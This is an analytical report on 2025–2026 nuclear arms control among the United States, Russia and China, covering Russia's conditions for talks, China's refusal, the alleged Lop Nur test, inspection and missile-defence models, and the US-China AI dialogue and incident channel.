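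Six weeks later Ryabkov was harsher. "Dialogue with the United States on strategic stability is closed," he said in comments that the Russian newspaper Izvestia published on 28 May, adding that it could resume only if Washington significantly changed its position. Aris reports these remarks in an article that wrongly treats New START as still in force, so its details need some caution, but Ryabkov's later statements agree with the main point.

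On 23 June he said there was no full dialogue, though Moscow had noticed American signals of interest in discussing some aspects of strategic stability, possibly between the two countries alone. Rossiyskaya Gazeta, the Russian government's newspaper, reports that he wanted to see noticeable shifts in US policy towards Russia first. "There are no such shifts," he said. In August he said Russia was open to dialogue in the right conditions. On 16 September he again said there was no dialogue, and that its prospects depended on whether Washington finally recognised the need to improve relations, according to the Russian news site Lenta.ru.

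The Kremlin called for talks over the same months. On 28 September Peskov said negotiations should have restarted "yesterday" and would need long, painstaking work by experts, according to The News International's *Are Russia-US arms talks heading for a restart?* (2026). He was responding to a White House statement that Trump had argued for three-way negotiations during Xi Jinping's visit to Washington. On 20 October Peskov said Russia had repeatedly called for dialogue to resume, according to Lenta.ru. A couple of hours later Vesti reported Ryabkov as saying he saw no preconditions for resuming it. On 17 November Peskov said arms control needed urgent discussion, and that Moscow and Washington should lead because they have the largest arsenals, according to Vesti.

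These statements are mostly compatible, though they sound contradictory. Peskov said that talks should happen, while Ryabkov said that they were not happening and that Washington would have to change before they could. Together they present Russia as willing and blame the United States for the delay. This is convenient for Moscow, but it doesn't show that Russia's willingness is insincere.

By early December, there was no visible sign that formal talks had resumed. Ryabkov said the day after the Shenzhen summit that he saw no grounds for them, and the Arms Control Association's December account of the summit describes no new US-Russian negotiations.

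### Why Russia has been easier to bring to the table than China

Washington and Moscow have negotiated limits on nuclear weapons for more than half a century. According to the Congressional Research Service, talks on strategic weapons began after the Soviet Union had roughly matched US nuclear forces and started building missile defences. The talks led in 1972 to the SALT I agreement on offensive weapons and the Anti-Ballistic Missile (ABM) Treaty, which limited missile defences. Limits are much easier to design when the two forces are roughly equal. If each side has about 1,500 deployed warheads, a common ceiling of 1,550 restricts both about equally, and neither has to accept a smaller force than its rival's.

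The two governments also have experience negotiating arms control. They set up a hotline after the Cuban Missile Crisis of 1962, agreed in 1987 to destroy all their ground-launched intermediate-range missiles, and made large cuts under START I after 1991. Officials on both sides therefore know how to define a launcher or organise an inspection, and they can start from old treaty texts. But experience has also given Russian officials reasons for distrust. The United States left the ABM Treaty in 2002 and the intermediate-range treaty in 2019, and Ryabkov called the record "almost a cemetery of international agreements".

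Russia probably also wants talks for the sake of status. Nuclear arms control is one of the few subjects on which Washington has to treat Moscow as an equal, and Russian officials often speak of equality. In August Ryabkov asked for "equal" engagement that took every factor affecting stability into account, according to RIA Novosti. The Deep Cuts Commission's *Future Formats of Nuclear Arms Control* traces part of the asymmetry in the two sides' interest in talks to the end of the Soviet Union, when stability with Moscow seemed less urgent to Washington and Moscow had a greater need to coordinate with the one remaining superpower. It is hard to measure how much status matters to Russian leaders, since they are unlikely to admit that they want talks for that reason.

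Russia also has a practical interest in knowing how large American forces will be, now that Washington is free to deploy its stored warheads. Ryabkov complained in April that Washington had said it was ready to start expanding its forces beyond New START's limits immediately. He also argued that NATO's military budgets and armed forces were far larger than any rival's. If he believes that, he has reason to want a ceiling on American nuclear forces, because it would remove one form of competition that Russia might struggle to afford.

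All these motives give Russia reason to want American restraint, and some also give it reason to want meetings, but they don't show that Russia would accept the deal Washington has in mind.

### Why Washington wants more than a two-way deal

The United States objects to another New START partly because of Russia's arsenal. DiNanno told the Conference on Disarmament, a negotiating forum in Geneva, that Russia's larger number of tactical nuclear weapons put the United States at an "intolerable disadvantage", and he criticised the treaty for leaving them out. He also wanted the next agreement to cover Russia's new types of weapon. According to the Congressional Research Service, New START did not cover two of these, a nuclear-powered cruise missile and an underwater drone.

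The Obama, first Trump and Biden administrations all tried and failed to negotiate verifiable limits on Russia's shorter-range nuclear weapons. Such an agreement would probably need much more intrusive inspections than New START's, because inspectors would have to count warheads as well as missiles and bombers. Trump accused Russia of grossly violating New START, and some members of Congress doubt that Moscow would comply with a new treaty.

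The other objection is that a deal between only the United States and Russia would limit American forces while China's continued to grow. In July, Marco Rubio repeated that strategic arms control had to include all three countries, Lenta.ru reported. But China refuses, as Peskov pointed out in September. If the United States waits for China, it gives up the chance to negotiate limits on the Russian tactical weapons that DiNanno complained about, and only Russia can agree to those limits.

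The Trump administration has not consistently demanded three-way talks. In January Trump told The New York Times that he would like to include China but "would do a deal with Russia without the Chinese". In February the State Department official in Geneva was open to any format, and in June Ryabkov noticed signals about two-way talks. Rubio and the White House then went back to asking for three-way negotiations. These changes may have left Russian officials unsure of the US position.

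### What Moscow wants first

Ryabkov's main condition is that the United States change its policy towards Russia, but he has not published a list of the steps this would require. In April he asked for respect for each side's "core interests" and an effort to deal with the contradictions that could lead to war. In September, according to the Moscow radio station Govorit Moskva, he complained that Washington was discussing secondary questions while trying to push Russia out of important markets, including energy. In his April speech he also accused the United States and Israel of attacking Iran under the cover of negotiations, which is presumably also a warning about negotiating with Washington.

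Ryabkov said in August that Putin had made restarting a strategic dialogue part of a wider effort to normalise relations and remove basic disagreements about security. The war in Ukraine is the largest of these disagreements. For Moscow they also include NATO's expansion towards Russia's borders, which Ryabkov called a direct threat. An American president could hardly satisfy Russia on all of this without affecting Ukraine and NATO allies, whose governments would not take part in the talks.

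Missile defence is a more traditional Russian demand. If the United States could shoot down most of the Russian missiles that survived an American first strike, Russian leaders might doubt their ability to retaliate. Ryabkov described Trump's planned Golden Dome shield as deeply destabilising and linked it to plans to put weapons in space and to new American deployments of land-based medium-range missiles. After talks in Beijing in February, he warned that Russia would respond if the United States deployed its Typhon missile launchers in Japan.

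Moscow also wants any negotiation to take British and French nuclear weapons into account. On 20 October Peskov said that Russia and the United States could not ignore them in a dialogue on strategic stability, according to RIA Novosti. In Moscow's view, NATO has three nuclear powers and a treaty with Washington limits only one of them. Ryabkov said in April that Britain and France planned to increase their arsenals and coordinate more closely on how they might use them.

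### Obstacles or bargaining positions?

One way to test these conditions is to look at what Russia did when nobody had met them.

| Condition | What Russia did while it was unmet |
|---|---|
| A changed US policy towards Russia | Met American officials in Washington and Geneva in February 2026 |
| A settlement in Ukraine | Offered in September 2025 to keep New START's limits for a year |
| Limits on US missile defence | Signed New START in 2010, eight years after the United States left the ABM Treaty |
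| Inclusion of Britain and France | Signed New START without them, and agreed to extend it in 2021 |

Russia has therefore been willing to talk, and to accept some limits, without the conditions it now sets being met. Those conditions look more like bargaining positions than real obstacles to a dialogue or a temporary freeze. The main one is also vague enough for Moscow to declare it met whenever it wants talks.

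But Russia's refusals may be more than opening bids. In October, according to Vesti, Ryabkov welcomed American efforts on Ukraine, spoke well of the prospects for energy cooperation, and took Trump's decision to postpone new sanctions as a sign that the White House wanted normal relations. On the same day, he said the conditions for a strategic dialogue were not in place. In June, signals about two-way talks had not changed his position either. If Moscow were only bargaining, it might have offered a small concession in return. Russian leaders may be holding out for more, or they may have decided that talks with this administration would achieve little.

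The conditions would also matter much more in a treaty with deep cuts. Britain and France together have about 100 launchers, by Kimball's count, which is one-eighth of the 800 that New START allowed Russia. If a new treaty halved Russia's ceiling to 400, the British and French launchers would equal a quarter of it, even if neither country built more. Missile defence would also matter more. For example, if American interceptors could stop 100 warheads, that would be about 6% of a Russian force of 1,550, but 20% of a force of 500. A Russian government might therefore accept New START's numbers again without any promise on either subject, but still refuse to go much lower.

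European talks with Russia might partly solve the British and French problem. According to Vesti, the Financial Times reported in November that European governments were discussing talks with Russia about limiting deployments of certain types of missile and about managing risk in ways similar to those used in the Cold War. If Britain and France took part, Russia could raise its concerns about them there, and the United States could negotiate separately.

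The dispute over scope will be harder to settle. Washington wants to discuss more kinds of Russian nuclear weapons, while Moscow wants to discuss missile defence, space and conventional forces. Both governments already had these agendas in 2021, before the full-scale war in Ukraine, so a ceasefire would not reconcile them. Negotiators could, for example, exchange limits on tactical nuclear weapons for limits on missile defence, but each government would then have to accept limits it has long refused.

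Neither side has yet had to find out what the other would accept. A formal American reply to Putin's offer would have tested Moscow's intentions better than anything that happened in 2026. Washington could still reply by proposing a year of mutual limits and a date for two-way talks. If Russia refused, its conditions would look much more like real obstacles.

### Has AI been on the agenda?

There is no good evidence that US and Russian officials have discussed AI in their talks. The 2021 dialogue agendas described by the Congressional Research Service include missile defence and outer space but do not name AI. One of the two working groups had a title broad enough to include it, and Russia wanted to raise "other issues", so officials may have mentioned it. Published accounts of the Alaska summit, the Abu Dhabi talks and the February meeting in Geneva describe no discussion of AI. In his April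 speech, Ryabkov discussed space weapons, missile defence and nuclear testing at length but did not list AI among Russia's priorities.

Russia's broad definition of strategic stability would make it easy to add AI to the talks. If talks have to cover every factor that affects stability, they would include software that tracks missiles or sorts warnings. The United States prefers to discuss only nuclear weapons, which would leave less room for AI, though its use in nuclear command and control could still fit.

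The United States and Russia could start with a political promise not to interfere with each other's nuclear command and control. The Congressional Research Service lists this among the risk reduction measures that some experts suggest when there is no treaty. The promise could cover AI-assisted cyberattacks without either side having to define AI or show the other its software. The service adds that it is uncertain whether Russia is willing to discuss risk reduction.

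## Why does China refuse nuclear arms talks with Washington and Moscow?

China's government argues that its nuclear arsenal is too small for three-way cuts to be fair, and that the countries with the most weapons must cut first. Chinese leaders probably also fear that inspections would make their weapons easier to destroy, especially if the United States builds better missile defences. American officials emphasise how fast China is expanding its arsenal. However, China did hold a formal nuclear consultation with Washington in 2023 and has quietly discussed nuclear testing with American officials this year.

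### The American case for including China

The day after New START expired, Rubio (2026) wrote in *The next era of nuclear arms control* that China had increased its stockpile from the low 200s in 2020 to more than 600 warheads and was on pace to exceed 1,000 by 2030. Independent estimates also put the current total at around 600. China would have to add about 100 warheads a year to reach 1,000 by then.

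Rubio insisted that China take part. He also wrote that Washington would reject terms that harmed the United States or ignored cheating, and would always negotiate "from a position of strength".

DiNanno made the argument at greater length in a speech to the Conference on Disarmament on 6 February, circulated in *Note verbale dated 6 February 2026 from the United States Delegation* (2026). He said that when Washington and Moscow agreed New START in 2010, China had a fairly small arsenal that suited its traditional approach to deterrence, and that it then took advantage of their restraint to expand. Soon after they extended the treaty in 2021, news emerged of three new Chinese missile silo fields. He said New START covered almost all deployed American nuclear weapons but "exactly zero" Chinese ones. He also accused Russia of helping China make material for warheads.

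How much China's nuclear buildup threatens the United States depends on what American nuclear weapons are for. If they are only for retaliation, a force that can survive a Russian attack can probably survive a Chinese one too, however many silos China builds. If American planners also want to destroy Chinese missiles before launch, each new silo is another target, which is why Austin Long favors adding warheads. Planners may also worry about fighting both countries at once. The United States would be well behind if it had 1,550 deployed warheads against Russia's 1,550 and perhaps 1,000 Chinese ones. DiNanno stressed American promises to defend allies with nuclear weapons, which suggests that he wants a force that can do more than retaliate.

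### The alleged test of June 2020

In the same speech DiNanno accused China of secretly carrying out nuclear test explosions, including one on 22 June 2020, and of preparing for tests with yields equivalent to hundreds of tons of TNT. China and the United States have signed the 1996 Comprehensive Nuclear-Test-Ban Treaty, which forbids all nuclear explosions, but neither has ratified it and it has never entered into force.

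Christopher Yeaw gave more details on 17 February, according to *U.S. releases new details on alleged secret Chinese nuclear test* (Brumfiel, 2026). He said a seismic station in Kazakhstan had recorded a magnitude 2.75 event about 450 miles away at Lop Nur, China's main test site. Yeaw saw "very little possibility" that it was anything other than an explosion.

Outside experts were much less sure. NORSAR, a Norwegian foundation that watches for nuclear tests, found that the mix of seismic waves was consistent with an explosion. But an earthquake can look similar, particularly when only one good station records it, and NORSAR could neither confirm nor refute the allegation. Liang's *U.S. Accuses China of Nuclear Test, Preparations* (2026) reports that the organisation that monitors the test ban detected two tiny events twelve seconds apart. Its network is designed to detect explosions of about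 500 tons or more, and these events were far smaller, so it could not establish their cause. CSIS's *Satellite Imagery Analysis of China’s Alleged 2020 Nuclear Test at Lop Nur* found nothing conclusive either way. By 17 February no other government had confirmed the claim, according to *Alleged Violation of Nuclear Tests Moratorium by China* (2026), from the Polish research institute PISM.

The small signal does not rule out a larger explosion. DiNanno said China had used "decoupling", which means setting off a device in a large underground cavity to muffle the shock. Ben Dando of NORSAR told Brumfiel that a magnitude of 2.75 would normally correspond to perhaps tens of tons of TNT. Liang cites a 2012 report by the US National Academies, according to which decoupling in rock rather than salt could make an explosion look 20 to 40 times smaller. An apparent 20 tons could therefore have been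 400 to 800 tons. According to the same report, the muffling is hard to predict, so anyone who tried this would risk discovery.

Chinese designers would learn more from each new nuclear test than American designers would, because China carried out 45 known tests before stopping in 1996, while the United States has carried out more than a thousand. Tong Zhao, who studies China's nuclear programme at the Carnegie Endowment, told Brumfiel that China might want to develop low-yield weapons for a limited war or new designs for hypersonic weapons. He takes the American claim seriously, partly because satellite images show new tunnelling and construction at Lop Nur.

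China's foreign ministry called the accusation "completely groundless" and said Washington was inventing an excuse to resume its own tests. Donald Trump had announced in October 2025 that the United States would test "on an equal basis" with other countries. On 11 February, Li Song, China's ambassador in Vienna, added that the test-ban organisation had detected nothing consistent with a nuclear explosion, according to the ministry's *China’s Permanent Representative to the UN and Other International Organizations in Vienna* (2026). Six days later, however, the organisation's head, Robert Floyd, said that its data left the cause of the two events open.

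The public evidence therefore fits both a small nuclear test and a natural event. Washington may have secret intelligence that settles the question, but Yeaw declined to say. The test-ban treaty contains procedures for investigating small explosions, but they cannot begin until the treaty enters into force, which both governments are holding up.

The accusation makes talks harder whether or not it is true. If China did test, it broke a promise that outsiders can barely check, and American officials have good reason to insist on inspections. If it didn't, Chinese officials have another reason to believe that Washington uses arms control mainly to accuse them.

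### China's case

Shen Jian, China's disarmament ambassador, replied to DiNanno's speech the same day, saying that "at this stage, China will not participate in nuclear disarmament negotiations" because its capabilities were not on the same scale as those of the United States or Russia (Fortune, 2026). In *Remarks by H.E. Amb. SHEN Jian at the High-Level Segment* on 23 February, Shen (2026) said it was "not fair, reasonable or realistic" to ask China to join three-way talks.

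China's argument that its arsenal is much smaller is still true but gets weaker every year. The United States has about 3,450 deployable warheads, including those in storage, according to estimates that CFR cites. China had about 6% of that number in 2020 and has about 17% now. It will have 29% if it reaches 1,000 warheads.

Three-way limits would have to deal with this gap, and every simple formula favours someone. An equal ceiling of 1,550 would let China more than double its arsenal. If all three countries cut by a third, the United States would have about 2,300 warheads and China about 400. A freeze would make the present gap permanent. Rubio and DiNanno didn't say in February which approach they preferred. Without a specific offer, Chinese officials can't rule out that the only purpose of three-way talks would be to keep China behind.

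Beijing instead wants the countries with the largest arsenals to cut them first. The State Council Information Office set out this position in *China's Arms Control, Disarmament, and Nonproliferation in the New Era* (2025), its first white paper on arms control since 2005. The paper says these countries should make "drastic and substantive reductions" that are verifiable, irreversible and legally binding, and that all nuclear-weapon states should join negotiations "when conditions are ripe". The government doesn't say how deep the first cuts must be, so it can always say that conditions aren't ripe yet.

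The closest thing to a numerical Chinese proposal comes from Trump. According to the Arms Control Association, he told Fox News on the morning of the Shenzhen summit that the Chinese had offered to stop building if the United States gave up 2,000 weapons. That would leave about 1,450 of the 3,450 American warheads, still more than twice China's current total. Trump was paraphrasing a private conversation, so this is weak evidence of a real Chinese offer, but negotiators could at least discuss it.

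In his published remarks at the summit, Xi Jinping did not repeat the demand that deep cuts come first. He may have been signaling flexibility, or he may simply have kept a short statement friendly. Only a month earlier, according to Lenta.ru, foreign ministry spokeswoman Mao Ning had called the American demand that China join nuclear disarmament talks unrealistic.

China also argues that how countries plan to use nuclear weapons matters more than how many they have. It has long promised not to use them first. It sent the other four P5 members a draft treaty on mutual no first use in 1994 and raised the idea again in 2024. Shen said in February that if Washington doubted China's promise, the nuclear powers could negotiate a legally binding version.

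A binding no-first-use treaty would still be almost impossible to verify, because inspectors cannot check what a country intends to do. It would also be a bigger concession for the United States than for China. American allies such as Japan and South Korea rely on the possibility that Washington would use nuclear weapons to defend them, and the treaty would remove that possibility unless an enemy had already used nuclear weapons.

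China's own plans also complicate the promise. The government's white paper lists early warning and "rapid response" among the capabilities China is improving. If American officials are right that China may be preparing to launch on warning, a false alarm could lead it to use nuclear weapons first while believing it had kept its word.

Chinese officials also say they keep the country's nuclear forces at the minimum level that national security requires. That minimum depends on how threatening they consider the United States to be, so they could say this with 200 warheads or with 1,000, and the claim can't be used to predict how large the force will get.

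### Why inspections could endanger a small force

In the white paper, China's government defends its secrecy by arguing that openness about intentions and policies matters most in present conditions. China's Ministry of Foreign Affairs' *Statement by the Chinese Delegation at the Main Committee I* (2026) adds that any transparency should be voluntary and should not compromise national security. In *How Should We Read China's First White Paper on Arms Control*, Rust (2025) takes the view that China was never likely to give a more detailed account of its arsenal.

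Secrecy can be sensible even for a government that does not plan to cheat. *Why Arms Control Is So Rare* (Coe and Vaynman, 2019) argues that fear of cheating can't fully explain why rivals keep building weapons when both would be better off agreeing not to. A country can prove its honesty by letting inspectors in, but inspectors who confirm that a base holds no banned weapons may also learn how to attack it. A workable agreement needs enough openness to catch cheating, but not so much that the inspecting country would gain by attacking or by building weapons to exploit what it has learned. Sometimes no level of openness meets both conditions.

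A simplified version of their model shows how good the inspections have to be. Suppose an agreement is worth 10 units to a country. A secret build-up would cost 1 unit and have a 20% chance of producing weapons worth 40, so the expected gain from cheating is 0.2 × 40 − 1 = 7. The country loses the benefits of the agreement if the build-up succeeds, because everyone then knows about it, or if inspectors catch it first. Let *p* be the inspectors' chance of catching a build-up that has not yet succeeded. Cheating does not pay if:

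10 × (0.2 + 0.8*p*) ≥ 7, which means *p* ≥ 62.5%

The country will refuse inspections that thorough if they would leave it too exposed to attack. Its rival will refuse anything weaker, so the two will not reach an agreement.

Coe and Vaynman find this pattern in several periods. Iraq had suspended its banned weapons programmes by 1996 but still obstructed the most intrusive inspections, because it believed the United States would use them to help overthrow Saddam Hussein. Between the world wars, the great powers limited large warships, which they could count through spying, but not armies or air forces. Most Cold War agreements covered weapons that each side could monitor by its own means.

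None of these cases involves China, but the theory fits it fairly well. Coe and Vaynman expect the problem to be worst in closed states where the armed forces run the relevant sites, because inspectors there may discover other secrets.

Inspections are riskier for a state with a small nuclear force than for one with a large force. For example, a hypothetical state has 100 launchers with one missile each. It expects 30% of them to survive a first strike if their locations stay hidden, but only 10% if inspections reveal them. If the attacker's defences then stop 8 of the surviving missiles, the state can retaliate with 30 − 8 = 22 missiles if the locations are hidden and 10 − 8 = 2 if they are known. With 400 launchers and the same assumptions, it would have 120 − 8 = 112 missiles or 40 − 8 = 32.

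The larger state loses more missiles because of disclosure, but the 32 that remain could still destroy many cities. The smaller state has only two left on average. If each launcher's survival is independent of the others', there is about a one-in-three chance that no more than 8 survive and nothing gets through. In a severe crisis, an attacker might be tempted by those odds.

The example is simplified. An attacker needs more warheads to strike 400 launchers than 100, so a larger share of the bigger force would probably survive. One missile can carry several warheads, and missiles on submarines might survive even if the state disclosed every launcher on land. The example also assumes that disclosure reveals where each missile is at the moment of attack, but an inspector who visits a base in March doesn't know where its trucks will be in June. Satellites can already see silos, though an attacker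 who can't tell which ones are empty has to target them all. A carefully designed agreement might therefore reduce survival by much less than the example's drop from 30% to 10%.

China also looks less and less like the small state. Under the same assumptions, if all of its estimated 550 launchers held missiles that could reach the United States, China would have 157 missiles left if it hid them and 47 if it disclosed them. Some of the silos may be empty, so the true numbers could be lower. But the security argument for secrecy was much stronger when China had about 200 warheads.

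### How Golden Dome changes the sum

In the white paper, China's government accuses the United States of advancing Golden Dome, the missile shield Trump announced in 2025, "without restraint". Sun Xiaobo, who heads the foreign ministry's arms control department, criticised the shield again on 29 April 2026, in a speech to a conference on the Nuclear Non-Proliferation Treaty.

China shares Russia's worry that a shield could stop the missiles left after an American first strike. The table uses the same imaginary states but varies how many surviving missiles the attacker can stop.

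| Missiles the defences can stop | 100 launchers, hidden | 100 launchers, disclosed | 400 launchers, hidden | 400 launchers, disclosed |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 30 | 10 | 120 | 40 |
| 8 | 22 | 2 | 112 | 32 |
| 25 | 5 | 0 | 95 | 15 |
| 40 | 0 | 0 | 80 | 0 |

If its rival had no missile defences, the smaller state could disclose everything and still expect to retaliate with 10 missiles. If the rival's defences could stop 25 missiles, the smaller state would have to keep its secrets to retaliate at all. If they could stop 40, it would need more launchers even if it kept its secrets.

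Missile defences therefore encourage the smaller state both to hide its launchers and to build more of them. If the defences can stop 25 missiles instead of 8, the state needs 47 surviving missiles to keep 22 for retaliation. That means about 157 launchers, 57 more than before. If it had disclosed their locations, it would have needed 170 more launchers instead of 57 to offset the same improvement in the defences.

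China has cheaper ways to respond to Golden Dome, such as decoys and missiles that carry several warheads, and nobody knows how many missiles the shield would stop in a war. But Chinese planners have to decide what to build years before they find out, so they will probably prepare for a shield that works well.

Besides defences, Chinese officials object to American intermediate-range missiles in Asia, which could threaten Chinese launchers and reduce the share that survives a first strike. If 20% of the hidden launchers survived rather than 30%, the smaller state in the example would keep 12 missiles instead of 22, even if the defences stayed the same.

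But Golden Dome cannot explain why the build-up began, because the silo fields became public four years before Trump announced it. Chinese officials trace the problem to the American withdrawal from the ABM Treaty in 2002, and earlier missile defences may have influenced their decisions. Golden Dome better explains why they would be reluctant to stop building now.

### The consultation of November 2023

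China and the United States held a formal consultation on nuclear arms control in November 2023. In July 2024 China suspended the talks, blaming American arms sales to Taiwan, the self-governing island that Beijing claims. In December 2026 the Arms Control Association still described the 2023 consultation as their last meeting on the subject, apparently not counting the preliminary contacts of February 2026.

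Taiwan was probably not the whole reason China suspended the consultation. The United States had sold arms to Taiwan for decades, including in the years just before China agreed to the talks. Chinese leaders may have found the later sales harder to tolerate. They may also have got little out of the talks and seen suspending them as a way to show their anger without losing much. If they had thought the talks were making an accidental nuclear war much less likely, they would presumably have suspended something else.

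China's position is similar to Russia's refusal to separate arms control from the war in Ukraine. Washington wants to discuss nuclear weapons while other disputes continue, but Beijing and Moscow treat talks as something the United States has to earn.

Contacts have continued more quietly this year. In September, Political Wire's *Trump Officials Press China On Suspected Nuclear Tests* (2026) quoted a Wall Street Journal report that the Trump administration had been holding talks with Beijing about China's growing arsenal and suspected tests. Officials met on the sidelines of multilateral gatherings, according to the Arms Control Association. In October, *US and China discussing reciprocal nuclear site visits* (Atwood and Winkie, 2026) reported that the two countries were discussing visits to each other's nuclear sites, an idea Washington was pushing.

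On 15 October, China's embassy in Washington said that China was open to arms control consultations if the United States respected China's key interests and created the conditions to resume them, according to the Russian state news agency Sputnik. The next day, Mao Ning dismissed disarmament talks as unrealistic. The two statements are compatible if Beijing is willing to discuss nuclear weapons with Washington but not to negotiate over how many China may have.

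But China has not been consistent about dialogue either. In April, Sun Xiaobo dismissed even the "strategic stability dialogue" that Washington was proposing (*Statement by Sun Xiaobo, Director-General of the Department of Arms Control*, 2026). He called it an attempt to shift responsibility for disarmament onto others and said China had "no interest". Yet in November Xi agreed in Shenzhen to a three-way dialogue about nuclear risks. Beijing may have changed its mind, or it may accept dialogue only when cuts are not the stated goal.

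### Weakness, ambition, secrecy or distrust?

China's refusal has at least four possible explanations, and several could be true together. Chinese leaders may fear that their nuclear force is too weak to survive if they disclose details about it. They may want to finish building their arsenal before they accept limits. China's political system may be too secretive to allow inspections of any kind. Or Chinese leaders may think that the United States would use talks to gain an advantage whatever China did.

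China's nuclear weakness could explain what it offers as well as what it refuses. The no-first-use treaty it offers would reduce the threat to its forces without revealing anything about them. But China has roughly tripled its arsenal since 2020 without becoming noticeably more willing to accept limits. Growing American defences may have offset some of the extra security, though it is hard to believe they offset all of it.

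The explanation that China wants to build up its arsenal before negotiating fits the timing better. Shen's phrase "at this stage" allows for talks once the arsenal is larger, and the Soviet Union began negotiating limits on strategic weapons only after it had roughly matched American forces. The best evidence against this explanation is Trump's account of a Chinese offer to stop building in exchange for American cuts. But Beijing might make such an offer as a bluff, expecting Washington to refuse.

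According to DiNanno, China still denies the evidence of its new silo fields, although commercial satellites have photographed them. The denial does not protect missiles that a rival can already see, but domestic secrecy would explain it. Chinese officials do, however, accept inspectors in other areas. By the end of 2024, China had received 701 inspections under the Chemical Weapons Convention, more than any other member, according to the State Council Information Office. Of these, 508 were at civilian industrial facilities, where inspectors would learn very little about how to destroy a missile force. The contrast suggests that China objects mainly to inspections that could weaken its defences, as Coe and Vaynman would expect.

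China distrusts the United States for many reasons, including the treaties Washington has left and its talk of negotiating from strength. A Chinese perspective in the Arms Control Association's *How Can the U.S. Engage China in Arms Control?* (2026) argues that the United States never took Chinese concerns seriously. China also has agreements with Russia that it lacks with the United States, including one to notify each other of missile launches and a 1994 promise not to use nuclear weapons first against each other. But Beijing still opened an AI dialogue with Washington this year, so distrust cannot fully explain its refusal to hold nuclear talks.

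China's weakness probably explains much of its traditional policy, but the wish to build up its arsenal before negotiating has become a more plausible motive as that arsenal has grown. Chinese leaders don't need to have settled on one motive, because all four have so far led them to refuse talks. China's future behaviour could help show which motives are behind the refusal.

| Explanation | Evidence that would support it | Evidence that would count against it |
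|---|---|---|
| Weakness | China becomes more open as its force gets harder to destroy | China has a secure force but still rejects limits that need no inspections |
| Building first | China rejects a freeze now but accepts equal ceilings near parity | China stops making new warheads well below American levels |
| Domestic secrecy | China keeps hiding facts that would not help an attacker | China lets Americans visit working nuclear sites |
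| Distrust of the United States | China accepts inspections from others that it refuses from Americans | Washington meets a condition that China has named, and China still refuses |

The discussions about site visits could provide some of this evidence fairly soon. A tour of a retired factory would reveal little about China's motives, since China has already invited representatives of non-nuclear states to a decommissioned nuclear facility. A visit to Lop Nur would be more informative. It would not show Americans where China keeps its missiles, so fear of a first strike would be a poor reason to refuse. If China refused even a reciprocal visit, the more likely reasons would be general secrecy, distrust, or something at the site that it does not want inspectors to find.

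## What have the United States and China agreed about AI?

The United States and China agreed in September 2026 to hold talks about AI and to open a line for warning each other about serious AI incidents. Two years earlier, in Lima, their leaders had said that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. Scott Bessent says that Donald Trump and Xi Jinping went further in November 2026 and agreed that humans should be involved in all military decisions that use AI, but the Chinese summary of their meeting contains no such agreement. These are political commitments, not treaties, and neither government has publicly explained how they would work.

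### Geneva and Lima

Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed to start government talks on AI when they met near San Francisco in November 2023. Their officials met in Geneva on 14 May 2024. White House and State Department officials led the American side, and the foreign ministry led the Chinese side. They compared how their governments handle AI's risks. The Americans then complained about China's misuse of AI, and the Chinese objected to American technology restrictions. The two sides issued no joint statement. That August they said they would hold a second round at an appropriate time, but it had not taken place when Biden left office in January 2025.

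The more important result of 2024 came in Lima on 16 November, when Biden and Xi affirmed the need to "maintain human control over the decision to use nuclear weapons", according to the White House's summary. China's summary included the same point. Less than two weeks before the Geneva meeting, an American official had publicly urged China and Russia to match a promise that the United States, Britain and France had already made. China had now done so, though only in a single sentence.

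The promise not to let a machine decide on nuclear war was easy to make, since neither government was known to be planning that. It was also narrow, because a leader could rely on AI for warnings and options without breaking it. Biden and Xi also said that military AI should be developed prudently and responsibly, but they did not define either word.

### How the talks restarted

The two governments held no talks on AI in the first 16 months of Trump's second term. Trump visited Beijing from 13 to 15 May 2026 and met Xi for the first time that year. On 19 May, the Chinese foreign ministry spokesman Guo Jiakun said the leaders had discussed AI and agreed to hold a dialogue on it between their governments, according to Xinhua's *China, U.S. agree on intergovernmental dialogue on AI* (2026).

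Chinese officials placed this under a new slogan, "a constructive China-U.S. relationship of strategic stability". The phrase uses strategic stability in its broad sense, so it does not commit China to discuss nuclear forces. An account from Fudan University (2026) in Shanghai credits the visit with moving AI into a more pragmatic framework for talks. In DigiChina's *What Trump and Xi achieved in Beijing, and what they left unresolved*, a forum hosted by Stanford University, the specialists were more cautious about how much the new channels would deliver.

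Officials next discussed AI four months later, on 20 September, during trade consultations in New York. Vice-premier He Lifeng led the Chinese delegation, and Bessent and Jamieson Greer, the US trade representative, led the American one. Despite its headline, Xinhua's *Chinese, US teams hold dialogues on AI related issues* (2026) is mostly about trade and has one sentence on AI, at the end. China's commerce ministry called this the first AI dialogue, presumably counting only from the agreement in May, since the Geneva meeting was more than two years earlier.

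The Americans arrived in New York with a proposal for an alert system for AI incidents that count as threats to national security, according to *US and China agree a super intelligence dialogue and incident channel* (Stan, 2026). Chinese negotiators had little time to respond. Yuyuan Tantian quotes people involved on the Chinese side as saying the schedule was so tight that the two countries planned to leave specific problems until November.

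Trump and Xi met in the Oval Office four days later for about 90 minutes. *‘Always under human control’* (Stan, 2026) reports the Chinese foreign ministry's account of the conversation. According to the ministry, Xi said that AI must stay under human control and that the two countries could continue their dialogue, exchange views on AI's risks and benefits, and jointly prevent its misuse. The ministry said Trump agreed that AI concerned the future of humanity and that the two countries should cooperate more on it. The White House had not published its own account by the next morning.

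### One agreement in two versions

Both governments published the results of Xi's state visit soon after it ended. The White House released *President Donald J. Trump Advances a Fair and Reciprocal Relationship with China* (2026). Xinhua's *China and the United States reach eight deliverables and understandings* (2026) gives the Chinese version and lists AI seventh.

The passages on AI in the two versions are nearly identical, so the negotiators probably worked from a shared draft. In both, the two governments will "exchange views on risks and benefits" and open "a bilateral communication channel" for incidents. *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026), from ChinaTechNews, sets the two versions side by side.

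| | White House | Chinese government |
|---|---|---|
| Name | U.S.-China Super Intelligence (SI) Dialogue | China-U.S. AI Dialogue |
| Status of the dialogue | The two countries "established" it | They "agree on the establishment" of it |
| Next exchange | "by November 2026" | "in November 2026" |
| Incident channel | For "SI incidents" | For "AI incidents" |

The difference in names mostly reflects Trump's taste in words. The White House said both leaders had agreed to use "super intelligence" instead of "artificial intelligence", but Chinese officials kept saying AI. In November, Xinhua's Chinese-language summary of the Shenzhen meeting used the Chinese for "super intelligence" when describing Trump's remarks and the usual word for AI when describing Xi's.

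The name could still cause trouble if somebody took it literally. In most technical writing, superintelligence means a system far more capable than any human, so the two governments could end up arguing during an emergency about whether a runaway hacking program was intelligent enough to report. Both evidently mean AI in general, and one sentence in the channel's rules saying so would prevent that argument.

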